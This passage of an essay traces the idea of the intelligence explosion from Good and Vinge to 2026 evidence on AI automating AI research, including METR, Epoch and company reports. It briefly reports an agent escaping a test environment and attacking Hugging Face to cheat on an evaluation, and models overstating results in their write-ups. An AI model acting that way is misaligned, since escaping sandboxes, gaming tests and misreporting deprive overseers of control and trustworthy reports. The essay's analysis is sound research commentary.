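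This corrects Good, who compared his machine with one person at a time. It agrees with Hanson about where progress comes from, and with Chollet that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation. On their account, the event would again be one of a series, so history would still be a guide to it.

However, a society can change who shapes events as thoroughly as a single mind can. Humans gained power over the fate of chimpanzees without anyone directing the process. The evidence from reasoning models also supports both sides, because if one model can contain a whole debate, one machine can have many of the advantages of a society. Thousands of copies of the same model might share the same goals and blind spots, and would then check one another much less effectively than thousands of different people do.

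Researchers can test whether people remain part of this society by necessity or only by custom. They could give the same long projects to groups of AI agents with and without human members, and repeat the comparison with each new generation of AI. As long as the mixed groups do better, people are contributing something that machines lack, and Evans and his colleagues have described the future well. If the human members come to make no difference, or slow the others down, the explosion could still be plural and social, but people would no longer be driving it.

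## How the idea spread, and the charge that it is a religion

Good's 1965 paper had few readers at first, and his 1970 call for an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines had even less effect. The 1970 paper became briefly famous because it revealed details of his secret wartime work with Turing, but nobody seems to have cited its discussion of superhuman machines until 2012. Thirty years passed before anyone founded an organisation devoted to such machines, and its founders wanted the machines built sooner. By September 2026, Fortune (2026) described recursive self-improvement as something that OpenAI and many other AI companies were pursuing. In between, the idea spread through science fiction, an email list and a popular book, and gained a reputation as a religion for engineers.

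### Vinge's fiction

Vinge's first version of the idea was "Bookworm, Run!", a story that the magazine *Analog* published in 1966. In it, surgery has given a chimpanzee named Norman Simmons human-level intelligence and a wireless link to an enormous database. He accidentally gains access to the United States government's main database and uses it to escape and to work out which people in the nearby town are Soviet spies, but his pursuers catch him near the limit of the link's range. The spies' memories then reveal that the Soviet Union has enhanced a dog in the same way.

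The story already contains the arms race that Vinge later used to argue that nobody could stop the Singularity. He wanted to write a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried to sell such a story to *Analog*, its editor, John W. Campbell, replied, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Campbell had noticed the difficulty that Vinge would later call an opaque wall across the future.

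By the 1980s Vinge was also writing about the idea outside fiction. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his list of his own work, describes the 1983 *Omni* column as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) gets around Campbell's objection by leaving out the superhuman minds. Its characters travel into the future inside "bobbles", spheres in which time stands still. Those who emerge after a certain date in the twenty-third century find no people on Earth. *Vinge, Vernor*, in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, likens the empty planet to "an abandoned playground". The characters cannot tell whether aliens destroyed humanity or people turned into something else.

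The survivors' belongings show how fast progress had become. People who left in the late twenty-first century have the technology of that time. Those who left later have more weapons than entire countries had in the twentieth century, and even leaving slightly later makes a significant difference among them. One survivor has spent most of 9,000 years exploring the galaxy and has found two civilisations that vanished in a similar way. The novel hints that singularities might explain why astronomers see no sign of other intelligent life. Vinge also proposed this kind of explanation outside fiction, and Bostrom rejected it in 1998 because he expected a superintelligence to spread visibly through space.

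Vinge said in 3:AM Magazine's interview *time will tell* that both stories are about amplifying intelligence, and that the earliest story he knew on the theme was Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die". In his fiction, he therefore worked out what the Singularity might look like to the people it left behind, but did much less with Good's feedback loop. Chalmers found that science fiction in general did little with the loop. The closest he noted to an intelligence explosion was "The Last Evolution", by Campbell, the editor who later turned down Vinge's sequel. In that story, people under attack by aliens design machines that design ever smarter machines, until the machines can win the war.

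### From a mailing list to an institute

The Extropians took up the idea in the 1990s, and in 1998 Hanson, Finney and Yudkowsky argued about Vinge's claims on the group's email list. In 1991 an Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus had coined the word "Singularitarian" for a person who believes in a Singularity. Later users changed its meaning to a person who acts to bring the Singularity about or to make it go well.

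People also picked up the idea without knowing where it came from. Chalmers recalls that as a graduate student in the early 1990s he felt he had thought of the intelligence explosion himself, though he now thinks others had probably influenced him. He had come across Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which discusses the idea. He first saw the word "singularity" in 1997, on Yudkowsky's website.

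In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote *The Singularitarian Principles*, which describes the Singularity as a secular, non-mystical event that is possible, beneficial and worth working towards. The same year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hoping to make the event happen sooner. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned to the problem of building "friendly AI". The institute thus became the kind of association that Good had proposed about thirty years earlier.

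Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* reached a much larger audience in 2005. It forecast that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people would eventually merge with computers. Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a period of change so rapid and deep that it would irreversibly transform human life and death, a far broader definition than Vinge's. He also made the subject personal, describing a singularitarian as someone who had reflected on what the Singularity meant "for his or her own life".

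### Twenty-six replies to Chalmers

Academic philosophers paid little attention until Chalmers gave a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit and turned it into his 2010 paper. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* then published 26 articles in response. Chalmers sorted them roughly as follows:

| Position | Articles | Authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsed a singularity as likely | about 4 | Hutter, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Tipler |
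| Leaned that way or were sympathetic | about 11 | Blackmore, Broderick, Corabi and Schneider, Dainton, Goertzel, McCorduck, Shanahan, Steinhart, Shulman and Bostrom, Voorhees, Yampolskiy |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | Dennett, Hanson, Prinz |
| Wholly sceptical | about 7 | Aleksander, Bringsjord, Greenfield, Heylighen, McDermott, Nunn, Plotnitsky |

The remaining article, by the philosopher Richard Brown, was mainly about consciousness. Six of the eight AI researchers in the group are in the top two rows. These articles show that by 2012 the idea had critics who said which premise they rejected. They are not a survey of academic opinion, because several contributors had promoted the idea for years and one, Carl Shulman, worked at the Singularity Institute.

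Of the seven complete sceptics, only Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky engaged with Chalmers's argument in detail. Bringsjord, for example, argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so a machine could be far more intelligent than Einstein without leaving that class. Greenfield, Heylighen and Nunn suspected that AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers answered that designers could give a machine a body and surround it with other intelligent systems, and that the argument works just as well if "intelligence" means understanding.

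McDermott and Dennett also thought that other dangers deserved more attention, such as environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, or society's dependence on the Internet. Chalmers replied that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having about a hundred people think hard about it, leaving thousands to work on the Internet and millions on the environment.

### The religious charge

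The science-fiction writer David Brin put the charge in historical terms in his 1998 comment on Vinge. For most of history, people who hoped to rise to a higher state tried prayer, good conduct or mental discipline. In the twentieth century, Brin argued, some turned instead to knowledge and technical skill, a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism". His examples include Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, space colonies and the nuclear power of the 1950s, which was supposed to make energy "too cheap to meter". He noticed that such dreamers often felt contempt for existing society, which can be unkind to "bright philosophers, or nerds".

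Sandberg took the Singularity seriously but worried about one version of it, the "Transcension", in which people become something more than human and unknowable. He called this version the most dangerous because it is so overwhelming. People end a discussion by declaring that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, just as a believer might say "It is the Will of God". They also come to see the event as destiny and feel helpless.

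The best-known form of the charge is the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod's joke that the Singularity is "the rapture for nerds". The phrase refers to the belief of some Christians that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The science journalist John Horgan repeated it in earnest in 2008. He called the Singularity a religious rather than a scientific vision, and complained that it distracted engineers and scientists from poverty, disease and climate change.

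Scholars of religion have made the comparison in more detail. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci argued that Moravec, Kurzweil and other popular writers on AI follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In his account, these writers are dissatisfied with the present world and the mortal body, expect a complete transformation soon, and hope to live on in a purified form, as software. Some of the overlap is explicit. The physicist Frank Tipler, one of the four contributors who fully endorsed Chalmers's conclusion, had written *The Physics of Immortality*, which Brin linked to the Catholic thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's vision of humanity combining into a single, almost godlike being.

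The resemblance to religion proves little by itself, but it becomes an argument if it explains why people believe. If many people would accept a story promising godlike minds and an escape from death regardless of the evidence, then the number of clever people who accept it, and their sincerity, are poor evidence that it is true. On this view, an outsider should give almost no weight to how many people in Silicon Valley believe it.

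### What the charge establishes

Kurzweil replied that his predictions came from data on the exponential growth of computing, not from a longing for transcendence. The dispute over his milestones showed that his data do not settle the matter, but he was right that data would settle it. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the theory partly because it sounded like the biblical creation, but later observations supported it. Similarly, the value of r in the economic models does not depend on whether anyone hopes to live for ever.

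The psychological explanation also fits some believers much better than others. It fits Kurzweil, who hoped to live to see the Singularity and benefit from it. It fits Vinge less well, since even the best outcome he could imagine disturbed him, and it hardly fits Good, who eventually compared humanity to lemmings. Apocalyptic religions also predict terrible events, but they usually promise that the faithful will be saved.

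The charge succeeds against certain ways of holding and defending the belief. Brin, for example, listed a century of failed technological dreams, then announced that he believed in "the high likelihood of a coming singularity" because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". Weapons of mass destruction were spreading, so he thought that people needed to become much wiser very quickly. That is a good reason to hope for a singularity, but it isn't evidence that one will happen.

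Sandberg's warning about destiny is the most useful part of the charge. Treating the event as fated gives anyone an excuse not to examine the argument, and gives developers an excuse to build the machine. A forecast should have conditions under which it would fail. Good's conclusion fails if machines cannot design better machines or if the gains shrink too fast, but the claim that some unimaginable transformation is coming has no such conditions.

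Calling an idea a religion can also be a way to avoid arguing against it. A critic who identifies the believers' motive still has to find the false premise in their argument, and four of Chalmers's seven complete sceptics did not really look for one.

### The companies adopt the idea

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He described OpenAI as primarily "a superintelligence research company". He said people were already using AI to find insights that would lead to better AI, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He expected a second loop in hardware, in which people would make the first million humanoid robots in the old way, and those robots could then run the mines, trucks and factories that produce more robots, chips and data centres.

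Altman kept Good's feedback loop and Vinge's vocabulary but dropped the idea of a break in history. In his account, the singularity happens "bit by bit" along a smooth exponential curve, and each new wonder becomes routine. He predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, though in Vinge's view nobody could foresee life beyond the event horizon. He also wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter" was well within reach. The phrase echoes a promise about nuclear power that Brin had used as an example of misplaced faith.

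If the singularity is gradual, it is hard to say when it began or to show that it hasn't. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Altman said within days that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and that Elon Musk agreed. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed because the agent was pursuing a task that people had set, could not sustain itself, and stopped when OpenAI shut it down. Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that on Altman's gradual view, people could take each new ability as another sign that the transformation had arrived. The charge that the idea is a religion has some force here, because Altman's version is compatible with almost any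 rate of progress, whereas Jackson named things that would change his mind.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published on 4 June 2026, is much more specific. Favaro and Clark define full recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. They write that Anthropic had not reached it and that it was not inevitable, but that it could come before most institutions were ready. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described the paper as arguably the most important development in a period when Anthropic was also in open dispute with the US government.

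Their evidence comes from inside the company:

- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits.
- In a standard test, Claude has to make a program that trains a small AI model run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.
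- Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, and asked Claude what it would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the AI's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier.

The last result is the most relevant to Good's argument, because choosing what to try next is the part of research that people still mostly do. It is also the weakest, because the researchers had picked moments when a person chose badly. In 127 other moments when the person had chosen well, the AI's suggestion beat the person's choice only about 20% of the time. Favaro and Clark say Claude was already superhuman at improving a well-defined experiment but still well behind people at choosing goals.

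They describe three possible futures. Progress might stall, which they think unlikely. AI might do most of the work while people set the direction, which they think the evidence points to. Or AI might build its own successors. They admit that they cannot predict what the third would mean for most people's daily lives. Their reason, which differs from Vinge's, is that they are unsure how very fast research would fit into a world where clinical trials, elections and friendships still take time.

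They would like the world to be able to slow or pause AI development, and expect Anthropic would do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This position doesn't describe AI development as destiny, but it leaves the company in the race that Vinge described.

OpenAI took a similar position in September. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that machine intelligence was beginning to exceed human intelligence in transformative ways, in line with Kurzweil's predictions. He said OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believed this was "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He also feared that nobody was prepared for the consequences, and called for voluntary slowdowns and international coordination. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined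 tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but admits that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

### What AI researchers told interviewers

Company strategy reflects the views of a few executives, but Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) sought the views of researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

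Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of them thought it would make every other risk worse, or that laws and institutions would fail to keep up. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 of the interviews included doubts about explosive growth, most often because of limits on computing power, so some people who feared automated research still doubted that it would lead to the explosion Good described.

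These proportions probably do not hold for AI researchers in general. Fewer than one in seven of those invited took part, and Field and colleagues found some of them by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Ten others came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view.

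The clearest division was between companies and universities. Everyone interviewed at a leading company reported regular discussions of self-improving AI, often encouraged by company leaders. One of them defended Vinge's word, saying that "though it is mocked, the term singularity is good". Academics were more likely to expect major obstacles, and some had hardly considered the question. One PhD student said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

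Participants explained the division in several ways. People inside the companies had seen earlier objections fail one after another. Believers tend to leave universities for the companies, so each place may attract people who already share the view common there. Companies also need investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate, while academics win respect by criticising. Interviews with the same researchers before and after they moved from a university to a company would show how much the move itself changes their minds.

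## How the early forecasts compare with AI at the end of 2026

By December 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them, and OpenAI had used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. No system had yet reached superhuman intelligence. Good's dates for such a machine had passed, while Vinge's and Kurzweil's still had years to run.

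### The dated forecasts

| Forecast | Event | Date given | Grounds | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, 1962 | Machines set off an explosion in science | 1978 | A guess | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not before 2001 | Expected large artificial neural networks that learn | Did not happen |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | Within a few decades | The succession of computer generations | Overdue |
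| Solomonoff, 1985 | Machine scientists multiply without limit | About 2036, on modest spending | Falling price of computing | Open |
| Moravec, 1988 | Computers match the brain's raw power | In 10 to 40 years | Hardware trend | Met, on his estimate of the brain |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Hardware trend | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Exponential growth of computing | Open |
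| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity, in his broader sense | 2045 | Exponential growth of computing | Open |

Good offered the year 1978 "for what it is worth". His only arithmetic was about cost. The human cortex has about ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches, so an artificial cortex would need a great many parts. His fallback, a machine that retrieves information brilliantly and writes quick but uninspired poetry, fairly describes the language models of the early 2020s. In 1970 Good sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and again expected an ultraintelligent machine fairly soon. Good was too early three times, which is stronger evidence against his forecasting than a single miss, since one miss does not refute a forecast of "more probable than not".

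Solomonoff's date assumes that people spend only $10 million a year from 2025. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) gives a projection of $250 billion for AI research and development in 2025 alone. With that much money, at the price Solomonoff expected, his equations would reach infinity in under six weeks. This did not happen, which counts against his assumption that hardware as powerful as a brain can do a scientist's work.

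Moravec's forecast concerned only hardware. In the 2000s the largest computers matched his estimate of the brain's computing power, but no thinking machine appeared then. Vinge had expected such a delay. His essay opened with a thirty-year prediction, and that period ended in March 2023. He added the range from 2005 to 2030 because a fellow writer, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the last thirty years promising results in thirty years. In his 2003 notes, Vinge still thought the range was reasonable.

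In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested a suspicion much like Platt's. From a collection of 257 predictions about AI, they extracted 95 that gave a date for human-level machines. More than a third of these put the date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Good's guess of 1978 was 16 years ahead, and Kurzweil's 2029 was 24. They found no support for another common suspicion, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They also reported that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's, but Katja Grace later found that this result came from a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

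The pattern suggests that many forecasters chose dates near enough to be exciting but too distant to be proved wrong soon. This is a reason to distrust dates given without a method, but it does not show that any particular date is wrong. Some recent forecasts do not fit the pattern. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. That forecast can be checked within thirteen months. Lifland and several of his co-authors belong to the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*.

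### Vinge's symptoms

Vinge also predicted that people would see automation take over higher and higher-level jobs as the Singularity approached. In *The coming technological singularity*, he cited existing programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design, which spared people low-level drudgery. Automation now handles much higher-level work, at least in AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that research staff there hand core tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegate all their coding.

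The "true technological unemployment" that Vinge expected is harder to find at leading AI companies, which still employ thousands of researchers. El Louadi cites an estimate that AI puts more than 300 million jobs at risk, but that figure doesn't measure how many jobs have been lost.

Vinge also expected ideas to spread faster, with even radical ones quickly becoming commonplace. When he began writing, an idea might take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the delay seemed closer to eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The history of his own subject fits the prediction. Nobody cited Good's 1970 warning for about forty years. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November 2026, and the Associated Press covered it the same day in Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly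 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Lifland and his colleagues had revised their forecasts by 10 November. This is weak evidence of a general change, however, because news about a famous company has always travelled faster than a remark in an academic journal.

The last symptom he listed was surprise, even among the researchers who took the decisive step. METR's assessment did surprise people who follow AI for a living. Less than three months earlier, the chance of AI speeding up progress as much as the assessment implied was under 4% in even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised only by other people's surprise, since Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times six weeks before.

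People misjudged how quickly systems they already knew to be capable would improve, whereas Vinge described the surprise of waking a machine that had seemed inert.

### Vinge's signs of failure

Vinge wrote that if no Singularity was coming, the first sign would be hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s. On the whole, this did not happen. Clock speeds mostly stopped rising in the mid-2000s, but engineers responded by running more processors in parallel, and the number of transistors on leading chips kept growing for decades.

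By 2003 Vinge was more worried about software. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, Vinge (2005) described a future in which hardware and software reach an equilibrium and programmers must choose between "software archeology and re-inventing the wheel". He set his novel *A Deepness in the Sky* thousands of years into such a future. In his 2003 notes, he recommended watching two trends: how well people managed large software projects, and how well they applied ideas from biology to huge networks of processors working in parallel.

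The trend in biological ideas turned out to matter more. Developers never learned to write a mind by hand, and instead trained large artificial neural networks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI methods as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, a process it calls simpler than ordinary software design but less interpretable. Developers have therefore avoided the problem of software complexity more than they have mastered it. That was enough to prevent the failure Vinge feared, but people still poorly understand how the resulting machines work.

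Vinge's half-serious law, that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's, has partly held up. Cunningham and colleagues found a logarithmic relation on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where each tripling of software efficiency adds about seven points. But the length of task that AI systems can complete has grown exponentially. Whether Vinge's law looks true depends on which measure is closer to what he meant by effectiveness.

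### How much of the research AI does

AI can automate a growing share of research without making progress faster, since a company might use it for small jobs that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. Even if AI did 26% of the necessary work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, a project would move only about 1.35 times as fast.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completed by itself with only high-level human supervision. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and they may miss the same errors as the models that did it.

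METR's time horizons measure ability more directly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons at a 50% success rate were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model of March 2025.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the doubling time had already fallen from about seven months to about four. A shrinking doubling time suggests faster-than-exponential growth, although METR also changed its tasks during that period. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The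 horizons themselves were much less certain, because a plausible systematic error could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared benchmark trends with what OpenAI and Google report about AI's work inside their companies. He extrapolated a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September for the best models at an 80% success rate. OpenAI's figure for real work was roughly 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter, and Google's was roughly 9 minutes, or 177 times shorter.

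This difference is partly because Naam compared the best model from any company with the models OpenAI and Google were using. When he compared comparable models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Staff may also give harder jobs to a system they trust, including some that nobody could do. But a gap of more than thirtyfold is too large to dismiss, and it shows that a long horizon on tidy tasks is a poor guide to reliability in ordinary research. Naam could not make the same comparison for Anthropic, which had not published such detailed data.

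METR found a similar weakness in its own tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks partly measure the ability to choose a worthwhile question, which is the part of research that Good's machine would most need to do without help.

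### Whether AI can invent a better method

Epoch AI tested this part of the loop in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. Its researchers asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Of the two models that had not seen the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of its gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method and still did not fully match it.

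Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). The agents had to answer two research questions. Human researchers had already answered both but had not yet published their answers, so the agents could not have learned them in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

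Two questions and one training method are a very small sample. Epoch AI's test also sets a high standard, because people chose the target after it had succeeded, and most human attempts to invent a better training method fail too. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same budget and starting point, without telling them which approach had worked. Even so, the results fit METR's finding about judgement. By mid-2026, agents could carry out a research project from start to finish, but their output was often of little value.

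### Whether progress has accelerated

METR had earlier tried to measure acceleration with randomised trials, in which chance decided whether programmers could use AI on a task. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the AI of early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down, while later models sped them up. The method then stopped working. Some developers refused to take part or withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most, so the trial would have underestimated the benefit. Others ran several agents at once, so the time each task took was no longer a very informative measure.

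METR instead assessed Anthropic using the company's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They compared how fast Anthropic's models had risen on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

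Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

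METR says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

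In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then stayed at the new rate. No one credited coding agents at the time, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly in late 2025, perhaps only because the company got the same benefit from reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did.

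This fits METR's view that AI was not the main cause at first. A late benefit from one technique would leave progress steady at its new rate, while a strengthening feedback loop would keep raising that rate. A single year of data after the change is hardly enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. METR's estimate likewise covers well-specified tasks.

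Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures imply that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. That would be a much larger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive, since progress also depends on computing power. They then kept only the simulations from their existing model that matched the new figure, which gave February 2027 as the median date for an AI that could replace human researchers. But the model had given the observed result a chance of under 4%, so it may be wrong about other things too. They looked for the reason it had failed and reached no firm conclusion.

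In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that the assessment persuaded him strongly that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Readers of the assessment often conflated these two conclusions. What happens after full automation depends on the returns to research effort, and even rapid progress toward it is weak evidence about those returns. In September, Chan and colleagues judged that productivity gains had not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

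### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss show the sharpest change of 2026. The company tested 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on internal code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

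overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one. He also thinks that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

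The old rate was not steady, though. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, then hardly changed for several years. The break in 2026 may therefore partly be a recovery from an unusually slow period. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw attributes the slow period to OpenAI's struggle to scale up pretraining, which lasted about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it released around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas, and used spare computing power it already had.

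That explanation doesn't require self-improvement, and gw is right to treat it as the default. OpenAI could test it by publishing when each important idea arose and whether a person or an AI had it.

Neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a break for OpenAI similar to the one in the loss figures, so a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls should not be taken as a sevenfold change in how fast intelligence grows. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, published on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. A model could then be much better at predicting text without gaining as much on tests where other models are allowed to reason at length.

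### Sixty years without validation

El Louadi, who teaches management at the University of Tunis, finished *Humanity in the Age of AI* on 30 November 2025, just before most of these measurements. He argued that sixty years after Good's paper there had been "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion. In his account, no system had shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. Experiments designed to produce it had yielded modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and people had conceived every important new design.

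This was still true of self-improvement without people a year later. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had not reached that point, and the agents in Epoch AI's test could not match one human discovery. But sixty years without an explosion show only that Good's dates were wrong. They are poor evidence against his argument, which concerns what would happen once a machine surpassed people at designing machines, because no such machine exists yet.

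El Louadi also relied on two trends, one of which was a smooth fall in loss, with no sudden bend that might indicate machines improving themselves. However, he calculated the losses in his "observed" curve from the growth in computing power, using a known scaling law, rather than measuring them. Such a curve would look smooth even if AI had begun to invent better algorithms, because the calculation leaves algorithms out.

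His other trend was the rising cost of each improvement. Annual spending on AI research grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains on an exam have to shrink as scores approach 100%. An intelligence explosion is also possible when each improvement takes more effort than the last, as the Jones equation shows.

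Within three months of El Louadi's paper, the trend in OpenAI's measured loss had bent sharply. By his test, that should count as a sign of self-improvement, but gw's explanation shows why it need not. A better test would be based on where improvements come from. The self-improvement that El Louadi found missing will have begun if a model invents a training method that its developers adopt, the next model invents a better one, and this continues for several generations without human ideas.
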